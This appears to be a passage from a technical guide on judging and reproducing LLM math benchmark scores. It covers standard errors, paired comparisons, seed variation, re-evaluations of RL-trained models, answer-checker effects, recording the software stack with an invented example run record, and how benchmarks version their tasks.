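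The repeated runs need different seeds, especially if the library is deterministic. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating a training run bit for bit with vLLM and the Megatron trainer, and a script that trains Qwen2.5 0.5B on GSM8K. Like deterministic inference, exact repetition is mainly useful for testing a single change, such as a library upgrade. It doesn't guarantee that the trainer and the inference engine agree, since the same mismatch can recur in every run.

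The evaluator should decide in advance which checkpoint to test, such as the one after the final step, or choose it using separate problems. Picking the checkpoint with the highest AIME score would favour lucky results. If the evaluator can do only one training run per library, they can still report which of the two checkpoints scored higher, but not which library trains better models.

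## Judging whether two published scores differ

Two equally good models can get different scores because of random variation or systematic differences between their evaluations. Repeated runs average out random variation, but not a systematic difference such as an extra BOS token or a checker that can't parse intervals. Error bars normally cover only random variation.

### The standard error of a score

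Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering each question correctly. Each response is worth 1 or 0, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

For *n* independent responses, the variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). The score is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error:

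SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of a score of 85% on MATH-500 is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. For a score of 30% on a single AIME run, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 3.1 points for the MATH-500 score and 16.4 for the AIME score.

The usual 95% interval, which is based on the standard error, is unreliable on small benchmarks. A model that answers all 30 AIME questions correctly would have a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval is 88.6% to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the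 time.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger supply, so a score also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. With *k* attempts per question,

SE² = (V_q + V_a / *k*) / *n*

where V_q is the variance in difficulty between questions and V_a is the average variance between answers to the same question. More attempts shrink only the second term.

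For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula for a single run gives a standard error of 8.26 points, so the choice of questions accounts for √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run part from 4.8 to 1.5 points, but the total standard error only falls to 6.9 points.

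Only the variation between runs matters when checking whether a new engine changed a model's score on AIME 2024, because the questions are the same. The choice of questions also matters when judging whether one model is better than another at competition math in general.

### Comparing the same questions

Suppose model A scores 85% on MATH-500 and model B scores 87%. If the two evaluations are independent, the standard error of the difference is

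√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.60² + 1.50²) = 2.2 points

The 2-point difference would have to exceed 4.3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But both models answered the same 500 questions, and the individual results contain more information:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 420 | 5 |
| A wrong | 15 | 60 |

The 480 questions on which the models agree don't affect the difference. With *b* = 15 questions that only B solved and *c* = 5 that only A solved, the paired standard error is

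√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(20 − 0.2) / 500 = 0.9 points

The 95% interval for B's lead is now 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the same 2-point difference is significant. It is also significant in a coin-toss calculation, because a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time if the models were equally good.

The paired test is more sensitive because models tend to find the same questions hard. The unpaired formula ignores this. It would be right for two models that disagreed on about 120 of the 500 questions, but these two disagree on only 20. If *r* is the correlation between the models' results, Miller's general formula is

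SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B

Readers often have only the two total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is about equal to that of one model's score. The formula gives this result when *r* is 0.5 and the models have equal standard errors. At 85% on MATH-500, a difference would therefore need to exceed about 3.1 points.

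Averaging several attempts per question makes the paired test even more sensitive. On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of questions usually contributes less than half as much to the paired standard error as the sampling of answers. If it contributes exactly half as much, averaging enough attempts to remove the sampling noise would reduce the standard error from 1.6 to 0.7 points, and the smallest significant difference from 3.1 to 1.4 points.

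Software can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes paired comparisons from lm-evaluation-harness results. Anyone comparing more than two models must also allow for the number of comparisons, as Mandujano Reyes (2026) explains in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 0.75 false positives on average.

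### How much scores vary between seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues give the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points. Fifteen points is too high for a standard deviation on AIME, which has 30 questions. If the answers to different questions vary independently, the standard deviation is highest when the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and that maximum is √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In their later results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points, and most on MATH-500 are below 2.

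*Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin et al., 2025) lists 64 runs of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B on AIME 2024, with scores ranging from 20.0% to 43.3%. The first four runs averaged 25.0%, the first 24 averaged 32.4%, and all 64 averaged 31.2%. A paper that used the first four runs as its baseline would therefore overstate its improvement by about 6 points.

The number of runs needed depends on the precision required. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 6 points, ten runs leave a margin of error of ±3.7 points. Sun and colleagues calculate that estimating an AIME 2024 score to within 1 point with 90% confidence takes 73 to 116 runs, depending on the model.

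The runs also need different seeds. When Sun and colleagues repeated evaluations 16 times with the same seed, the 1.5B model's average never changed after the first run in 37 of 48 tests.

### Reinforcement-learning gains under one stack

Differences between published evaluations can make a training method look better than it is. To test this, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. They used one version of lighteval with vLLM, one type of rented machine, and ten seeds for each AIME exam. They tuned the sampling settings separately for each model.

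*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later evaluated many of the same models with 32 attempts per question and a shared prompt family and checker. The table compares the AIME 2024 scores, in percent. The three trained models started from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B.

| Model | Developers' score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
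|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 28.7 | 31.15 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.94 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 34.7 | 31.46 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.54 |

Open-RS3's published score is 17.8 points above the starting model's, but the difference was 1.0 point in the first re-evaluation and −0.2 in the second. A single lucky run is not a very convincing explanation for the published score of 46.7%, which means 14 correct answers, because the starting model never got more than 13 in Sun and colleagues' 64 runs. The developers may have picked the best of several runs or checkpoints, or used a setup that suited the model better, but the scores alone can't show which.

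The evidence on STILL-3 is less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement, but their figures show a gain of 6.0 points with a standard error of about 2.3 from sampling. Tu and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points, and their estimate is more precise because they used more attempts. Most of the published gain therefore probably came from how the models were evaluated.

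DeepScaleR still showed a gain, though of 7 to 8 points instead of 14. It also improved on other benchmarks, which matters because a gain on 30 questions could be specific to those questions. In Tu and colleagues' evaluation, it beat the model it was trained from by 6.5 points on AIME 2025, 8.1 on AMC 2023 and 3.8 on MATH.

FastCuRL, another model with the same starting point, gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025. The two gains differ by 2.9 points, about one standard error, so chance could easily explain the difference, though Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. Light-R1, which started from the 7B version of the DeepSeek model, gained 0.7 points on AIME 2024.

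Reinforcement learning produced much larger gains when it started from Qwen's base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. On MATH-500, Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 64.3% to 79.4%, and Open Reasoner Zero raised Qwen2.5 7B from 64.6% to 83.9%. Oat-Zero scored below Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which reached 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six benchmarks.

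Even with a fixed software stack, some of these gains may come from having seen the problems in training rather than from better reasoning. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Tu and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-Math 7B only the first 80% of each problem's text. It still answered 58% of MATH-500 problems correctly but none from AIME 2025, which suggests it had seen many of the older problems in training.

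Re-evaluation can raise scores as well as lower them. Tu and colleagues made 14 comparisons with published results, and the new score was higher in six. They warn that some of the published scores were based on different measures or numbers of attempts, so the gaps don't show the effect of any single choice.

### lighteval and evalchemy

The same calculations help interpret Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison of two harnesses on AIME 2024. S1.1-7B scored 4.5 points higher with lighteval than with evalchemy.

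Each score is the average of three runs. In the team's separate ten-seed evaluation, S1.1-7B had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. The standard error of the difference is therefore about

√(3.2² / 3 + 3.2² / 3) = 2.6 points

Lighteval's score is 4.5 points higher than evalchemy's, but the difference is 1.7 standard errors, so it isn't statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from evalchemy scoring 0.6 points higher to lighteval scoring 9.6 points higher.

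DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B had identical scores with both harnesses, but with its standard deviation of 4.8 points, the data are consistent with a true difference of up to 7.7 points in either direction. The experiment is too small to support or rule out the paper's general estimate of 1 to 2 points. Detecting a 2-point effect for S1.1-7B would take about 20 runs with each harness.

### A training gain that depends on the checker

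Scoring a large number of responses doesn't remove systematic error from a comparison. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* gives MATH-500 scores for Qwen3 models before and after training with CRISP, a method for shortening responses. CRISP prompts the model to be concise, then trains it to respond the same way without the prompt. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's average response length fell from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050.

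These are the scores with the three checkers described earlier, in percent:

| Model | Checker | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" line, string comparison | 18.55 | 84.97 | +66.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Box added, string comparison | 78.15 | 85.70 | +7.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | −3.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" line, string comparison | 35.05 | 84.17 | +49.12 |
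| Qwen3-14B | Box added, string comparison | 71.73 | 84.55 | +12.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53 | 91.00 | −3.53 |

Each score covers 4,000 responses, so another set of runs would give almost the same changes. The 66-point gain in score is real and would be statistically significant, but it is not a gain in the model's math ability.

Before the training, Qwen3-8B usually left out the requested "Answer:" line, so searching for a boxed answer added 59.60 points to its score. After the training, the search added only 0.73 points, which implies that nearly all the responses that could earn credit now had the line. Following the requested format therefore raised the model's score under the strictest checker.

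The model also began to write its answers more plainly, for example as `1/2` instead of `\dfrac{1}{2}`. A string comparison that first cleans up the answers can match more of these plainer ones, which helps explain the 7.55-point gain with the second checker.

The apparent loss with Math-Verify occurs because the checker misses some of the trained model's answers. Many of the model's responses end in an "Answer:" line with no box. Math-Verify can extract a number from such a line, but it misses words, multiple-choice letters, and some fractions and sets without LaTeX delimiters. The post gives "Evelyn" and "north" as examples of missed words.

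To fix this, CRISP added a second pass that puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and sends it to Math-Verify again. This marked 129 more of the trained Qwen3-8B's responses correct, raising its score by 3.23 points. Before training, it added at most 0.73 points. With this fourth checker, training therefore lowers Qwen3-8B's score by 0.1 to 0.9 points, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance. For Qwen3-14B, the second pass added 5.47 points after training, turning the 3.53-point loss into a gain of 1.2 to 1.9 points.

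Using the same checker before and after training is therefore necessary, but it isn't enough if the checker handles one answer format better than the other. Using different checkers can be worse. Someone who copied the baseline of 78.15% and graded the trained model with Math-Verify would report a gain of 14.85 points, which is larger than the gain measured with either checker alone.

### How evaluation choices can inflate a claim

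Sun and colleagues tested several choices that papers often don't report, using 64 attempts per question. Switching between versions of the AIME data that treat the diagrams differently changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Putting the instructions before the question instead of after it changed AIME scores by less than 2 points, as did splitting the model across two GPUs.

The smaller effects may be due to chance. The paper compares each change with the difference between two identical evaluations, which happened to be 0.0 points for the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, so any change in that score looks like an effect. But with a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, two averages of 64 runs typically differ by about a point. A 3.9-point difference is much harder to explain by chance.

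Comparing a new model with a copied baseline can make the effect of such choices look like a gain from training. The 1.5B model's official score on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, is 33.8%, but Sun and colleagues got 40.3% when they always listed the correct option first. Someone who tested a new model in that format and copied the official baseline could report a 6.5-point gain without having improved the model. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning the baseline under the same conditions. Their subtitle refers to "strategic overclaiming", but their experiments show only that such claims are possible, not that anyone made them deliberately.

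Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement-learning papers for low baselines and concluded that most of the claimed gains were unclear. One paper, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. The paper put the untrained model's score at about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%.

The second evaluation might have raised the trained model's score as well, so it would be wrong to subtract the 15-point difference from the claimed gain. Finding out would require evaluating both models on the same stack. Chandak and colleagues ask papers to publish their trained weights and individual responses, which would make this possible. Without them, the low baseline is a reason to doubt the size of the gain, but it doesn't show that the gain was zero.

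### Five checks for a reader

The order matters, because a significance test is of little use until the scores are comparable.

1. **Did the same checker grade both models?** It should have the same version and settings, and it should be able to read both models' answer formats. A large change in the number of answers it couldn't extract is a warning sign.
2. **Were the engine and settings the same?** This includes the prompt, the version of the benchmark and the length limit. The temperature can differ if each model uses its developer's recommended value, or if the evaluator tuned both models equally on separate problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points.
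3. **Do the scores use the same measure and a similar number of runs?** Pass@1 can't be compared with a majority vote or with the best of several attempts. Two Pass@1 averages with different numbers of runs are comparable, but the one with fewer runs is less certain.
4. **Did the evaluator rerun the baseline?** If not, the first three checks have to cover the paper that the baseline came from.
5. **Is the difference larger than the combined uncertainty?** A paired test is best. If only averages over several runs are available, the sampling error of the difference is √(s_A² / k_A + s_B² / k_B), where s is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of runs. The difference should be about twice that. This formula covers only these particular questions, so a claim about math ability in general also needs a gain on other benchmarks.

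If a comparison fails one of the first four checks, the difference may still be real, but readers can't tell from the published scores how much of it comes from the model.

### When information is missing

A reader who knows only the two scores and the benchmark can still estimate the random variation. If a paper doesn't give the number of runs, the safest assumption is a single run. In that case, a difference of one or two questions on AIME means very little. On MATH-500, Wang's rule gives a rough threshold for judging whether two scores differ.

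If the software is unknown, no such formula exists. Measured effects give some sense of scale. Pape and colleagues found gaps of up to 16.6 points between engines, and the Open LLM Leaderboard's new checker raised scores by 4.66 points on average. Larger effects are possible, but most well-configured stacks differ by much less, so these figures can't serve as a margin of error.

Knowing the direction of a bias, without its size, can be enough to support a conclusion. If a new model beats an old one even though the new model's checker is known to reject more correct answers than the old model's did, fixing the new model's checker would widen the lead. If a checker accepts almost no wrong answers, the score is a reasonable lower estimate of how many questions the model solved in that run, even if the checker rejected some correct answers.

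Artificial Analysis published a MATH-500 score of 99.4% for GPT-5, and Vals AI published 96.0%. The unpaired standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 3.4-point gap. The unpaired formula also allows for different random samples of questions, so it's unlikely that Vals AI simply drew a harder set. If both companies tested the same version of GPT-5, the gap probably comes from a systematic difference between their evaluations. In that case, a gap of only a few points between one model's score from Artificial Analysis and another model's score from Vals AI isn't a sound basis for ranking the two models.

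## Recording and publishing the software stack

Gaps like the one between GPT-5's two MATH-500 scores often stay unexplained because the evaluators published too little about their software. Evaluators can record the stack in a few minutes during a run, but may be unable to reconstruct it a year later.

### How often papers report their software

Pape and colleagues surveyed over 35,000 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at five machine-learning and language-processing conferences. After a keyword search, a language model selected 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves or used them through a hosting company. The language model then looked in each paper for a link to the code and the name of the inference engine. A script searched each GitHub repository for files that describe the software environment, such as `requirements.txt` or a Dockerfile.

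| What the paper provided | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code with an environment file | 3,860 | 42.8% |
| GitHub code without one | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| GitHub repository deleted, empty or without code | 460 | 5.1% |
| Link to another site, not inspected for environment files | 663 | 7.4% |
| No code, but the engine's name | 820 | 9.1% |
| No code and no engine name | 1,437 | 15.9% |

Of the 2,257 papers without code, 36% named the engine. A name counted even without a version, so fewer papers probably gave the version. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories, about 63% had an environment file, and among those that contained any code, 68% did.

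The team checked 50 papers by hand at each stage and agreed with the language model on 88% of its decisions about relevance, 96% about code links and 94% about engines. With a sample of 50, the true agreement on relevance could be from 76% to 94%, so the counts are approximate.

An environment file is weak evidence that a reader can rebuild the setup. The survey counted even Makefiles, which may contain only commands for compiling a program. It also didn't check whether the files listed exact versions, and a file without them can install different software from month to month. Different files can also produce the same setup. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) points out that the installer may still choose the same version after someone edits a version requirement.

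It is therefore better to record what the machine actually has installed. The command `pip freeze > requirements.txt` saves the exact version of every Python package. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) recommends it because it found a `requirements.txt` or `environment.yml` file in only 39.2% of the ICML conference projects it examined.

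Leaderboards and other published results have similar gaps. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected more than 200,000 results in a shared format. In 98% of the rows, the platform that ran the model was missing or marked unknown. A few large sources dominate that figure, but even when the 31 source formats are weighted equally, only 27% of rows included the platform and 23% included the temperature.

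### What to record

Pape and colleagues recommend recording different details for each way of running a model, because evaluators control more of the software when they run the model on their own machines. Their lists cover only inference, so the first table below adds the dataset and the answer checker. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software-engineering evaluations, also calls for the versions of the benchmark and the evaluation tools.

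For a model on the evaluator's own hardware:

| Record | Failure it helps to diagnose |
|---|---|
| Engine, version and launch options | A hidden default or a bug in one release |
| Model revision and number format | Updated weights, or a compressed copy |
| Chat template and the token IDs of one prompt | A missing or duplicate BOS token |
| Decoding settings, reasoning effort and length limit | A repetition penalty, an ignored setting or truncated responses |
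| GPU model and count, driver and batch settings | Differences in rounding |
| Seeds | Repeated attempts that are copies of one run |
| Dataset revision and question IDs | Different or corrected questions |
| Harness commit and task version | A changed prompt or extraction rule |
| Checker, its libraries and its settings | Correct answers marked wrong |
| Time limits and CPU | Timeouts counted as wrong answers |

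Question IDs matter because the same settings can select different questions. When Batzner and colleagues reran an evaluation from HELM, another harness, their run and the official one contained different examples from one dataset. They traced the mismatch to a change in the order of the dataset's rows.

A hosted model needs the same information about the dataset, harness and checker, but the evaluator can record only what the service reveals about inference:

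| Record | Failure it helps to diagnose |
|---|---|
| Provider, service tier and exact model name | A faster but less accurate version |
| Start and end dates | An update by the provider |
| All request parameters | A default that differs between providers |
| Model revision or system fingerprint | A change partway through the run |
| Input and output tokens for each response | An altered prompt, low reasoning effort or an output limit |
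| Failed requests and retries | Connection errors counted as wrong answers |

Failed requests can make up a large share of the attempts on a small benchmark. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, 8 of the 48 attempts ran into API errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that these attempts generally counted as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, and the score alone doesn't show that errors cut short a sixth of the attempts.

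A system fingerprint is a code that some services return to identify their current setup. A new fingerprint shows that the setup changed, but the text can differ even when the fingerprint stays the same. According to tianpan.co's *the deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), OpenAI promises in its documentation only that outputs "will mostly be identical" when the fingerprint, seed and request parameters match.

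For a model reached through a router, the evaluator should also save:

| Record | Failure it helps to diagnose |
|---|---|
| Router, API version and routing policy | A change in how the router chooses providers |
| Provider and model for each request | One faulty provider among several |
| Retries and fallbacks | A switch to another provider or model |
| Raw response and its metadata | A parameter that the router dropped or translated |

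Suppose a router sends 2,000 requests to a provider where the model scores 93% and 500 to one where it scores 80%. The combined score is 90.4%, which makes the model look slightly weaker. If each response is labeled with the provider's name, readers can calculate the two scores separately.

### A complete record for MATH-500

The run below is invented, including its shortened hashes and its results. The package versions exist, but nobody has necessarily tested them together.

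```yaml
run: math500-qwen3-8b, 15-16 June 2026

model:
  repository: Qwen/Qwen3-8B
  revision: 1a2b3c4...
  number_format: BF16, no compression
  chat_template_sha256: 5d6e7f8...
  thinking: on

dataset:
  repository: HuggingFaceH4/MATH-500
  revision: 2b3c4d5...
  questions: all 500, in file order
  file_sha256: 6e7f8a9...

harness:
  name: lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.12
  commit: 3c4d5e6...
  task_file: math500_boxed.yaml, version 1
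  request_timeout: 3600 s
  retries: 0

prompt:
  system_message: none
  solved_examples: 0
  text: >
    {question} Please reason step by step, and put
    your final answer within \boxed{}.
  token_ids: prompts.jsonl

engine:
  name: vLLM 0.22.0
  tensor_parallel_size: 1
  max_model_len: 40960
  max_num_seqs: 64
  max_num_batched_tokens: 8192
  prefix_caching: off
  cuda_graphs: on
  batch_invariant_mode: off

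decoding:
  temperature: 0.6
  top_p: 0.95
  top_k: 20
  min_p: 0
  repetition_penalty: 1.0
  max_new_tokens: 32768
  seeds: [11, 12, 13, 14, 15]   # one full pass each

machine:
  gpu: 1 x Nvidia H100 80 GB
  driver: 580.95.05
  cuda: "13.0"
  cpu: 16 cores, 128 GB of memory
  container_digest: sha256:4d5e6f7...
  python_packages: pip-freeze.txt

checker:
  math-verify: 0.9.0
  latex2sympy2_extended: 1.11.0
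  antlr4-python3-runtime: 4.13.2
  sympy: 1.13.3
  text_graded: everything after the reasoning block
  extraction: LaTeX, then plain expressions
  order: reference answer first
  decimal_places: 6
  allow_set_relation_comp: false
  parsing_time_limit: 5 s
  comparison_time_limit: 5 s
  parallel_processes: 8

results:
  correct_per_seed: [482, 479, 481, 484, 480]
  pass_at_1: 96.24%             # 2406 of 2500
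  hit_length_limit: 21
  no_answer_extracted: 24
  checker_timeouts: 2
  failed_requests: 0
  responses_and_verdicts: samples.jsonl
```

The record includes settings left at their defaults, because defaults can differ between versions. For example, Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology* fixes the temperature and length limit for MATH-500 but leaves top_p and top_k to the engine's defaults, so someone repeating a run needs to know which values the engine used.

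The evaluator should generate as much of the record as possible from the running programs, because a hand-written file can describe the setup someone intended to use rather than the one that ran. It is better to mark an unknown value "unknown" than to leave it blank, since readers may take a blank to mean the default.

The harness version doesn't identify the engine version. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the base lm-evaluation-harness package has not included transformers or PyTorch since December 2025, so users install an engine separately.

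A dataset's address may stop working too. The original MATH dataset disappeared from Hugging Face in January 2025 after a copyright complaint. Inspect Evals' *MATH* documentation, which covers another version of the benchmark, describes switching to a different copy. The file hash in the record would show whether such a copy has exactly the same contents.

### Which practices to start with

The order below puts inexpensive practices first.

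| Practice | Cost | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save responses and verdicts | About 50 MB for the run above | Lets anyone test another checker or make a paired comparison | Can't explain why two engines wrote different text |
| 2. Pin exact versions | A few minutes | Prevents unnoticed upgrades | Repeats any fault in the pinned versions |
| 3. Publish a container | Some setup time and several gigabytes | Preserves the libraries and system tools | The driver and GPU can still differ |
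| 4. Test a second engine | Minutes for 20 questions, or a full extra run | Reveals hidden defaults and engine bugs | Misses faults that both engines share |
| 5. Use deterministic mode | About 10% to 63% more time in published tests | Makes a run repeatable | Doesn't make the score more accurate |
| 6. Rerun baselines | A full evaluation for each baseline | Removes differences between two teams' stacks | The checker may still favour one answer format |

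Rerunning baselines is the most important step for any claim that one model beats another. It is last in the table only because it takes the most resources. Deterministic mode is the easiest to skip, since averaging several sampled runs already reduces the effect of rounding.

The storage estimate for saved responses assumes 2,500 responses of about 5,000 tokens each. Saved responses can reveal faults that the evaluator missed and that a score alone would not show. In the forum thread about Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, SandInTheDunes quoted a Reddit user who had read the raw answers behind the model's low score on the Open LLM Leaderboard and noticed that correct ones "were all counted as invalid".

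*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that releasing results for each question should be standard practice, and its archive already holds 10 million responses. One objection is that publishing responses can expose private test questions, which developers might then use in training. This hardly applies to MATH-500, which is already public. For private benchmarks, evaluators can publish the verdict for each question under an anonymous ID, along with full responses for a few public examples.

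Containers help most when the original code has no list of packages. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) built containers automatically for research notebooks and reports a 71.5% success rate for notebooks without a requirements file, though running successfully didn't guarantee the same results. Someone should also test a container on a second machine before publishing it. Some conferences award badges to papers that share their code and data, but *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025), a study of 640 papers, found that a badge often shows only that the files exist.

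A full run on a second engine takes about as long as the first if both engines are fast. With Llama 3.1 8B and one request at a time, Pape and colleagues measured 107 tokens a second on vLLM and 109 on SGLang. Transformers produced 76, but it falls much further behind with larger models, so with those models it makes sense to use it only for the 20-question test.

The finished record can go in the paper's code repository or in a shared database such as Every Eval Ever, which has a program that converts lm-evaluation-harness logs to its format. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show the score on the model's page with a link back to the record. Sharing results also saves the cost of reproducing them, which IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts at up to $370,000 for those in the database.

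### How benchmarks number their versions

A task version is useful only if the developers change it whenever scores might change. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's harness, labels each version with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number rises when a change to the questions, prompt or scoring could affect results, and the letter changes when users have to run the task differently. Scores are therefore comparable between 3-A and 3-B but may not be between 2-A and 3-A.

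The collection's MATH task moved from version 2-A to 3-A on 4 May 2026. The developers corrected how the checker handles single dollar signs and certain spaces in LaTeX. They also improved how it finds the final "yes" or "no" when a language model grades an answer. The changelog doesn't include the effect on scores, so anyone comparing a score from April with one from June would have to measure it.

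The version number of the whole package gives much less warning. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes scorer fixes as patches, which change only the last part of the number (e.g. from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3). Many users would assume such a small change can't affect a score.

The MATH task in lm-evaluation-harness also has its own version number. lm-eval's *MATH* lists version 2.0, from February 2025, which added Math-Verify as another measure. Version 3.0, from 21 August 2025, began passing the full solution and response to Math-Verify's parser. This change probably fixed the fault that gave reference solutions a score of only 70%, since Schaeffer and colleagues warn about scores from before 23 August.

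Liquid AI puts the version in the benchmark's name. Its *MATH-500* page lists the current one as `eval_math_500_2026.10.1_ctx32768`, which includes the dataset version and the token limit. Scores under different names are not meant to be compared directly.

Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath shows why it matters whether a correction changes the grader or the problem. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the hardest problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other was in the problem itself, so models had to solve a corrected version. Epoch AI reran that problem only for models that had scored above 10%. The private set has 48 problems, so any lower-scoring model that could have solved the corrected version kept a score about 2 percentage points too low.

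A much larger revision followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems, removed 12, released the result as version 2 and kept the version 1 page available.

### Correcting a checker without losing old scores

Fixing a checker makes new scores more accurate but can mean they are no longer comparable with old ones. In October 2024, the Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers defended its strict answer format in a reply to ChuckMcSneed, partly because it matched the method of an earlier paper, Minerva. Four months later, Hugging Face replaced the checker and re-evaluated every model.

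Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two ways to keep scores comparable: rerun the old models with the new version, or test new models with the old one. If only the grading has changed, regrading the saved responses is enough.

Keeping the old version of a checker is reasonable for reproducing a published result or continuing a long series of scores, but it is a poor way to rank models if the checker is known to be faulty. If the checker misses boxed answers, as the leaderboard's old checker did, the ranking can become less accurate as more developers adopt that format.

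Adding the average gain to every old score doesn't work either, because the leaderboard's new checker helped some models far more than others.

The best compromise is to report both the original and corrected scores, as after a library upgrade, with the corrected one as the main result. Similarly, nobody can overwrite a published result in the *Every Eval Ever* database, so a correction appears as a separate, visible change. When two harnesses gave LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the database kept both.

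Some old models can't be rerun because the provider has withdrawn them. A new checker can still grade their responses if the evaluator saved them. Otherwise, the models' scores should stay in a separate table under the old version.
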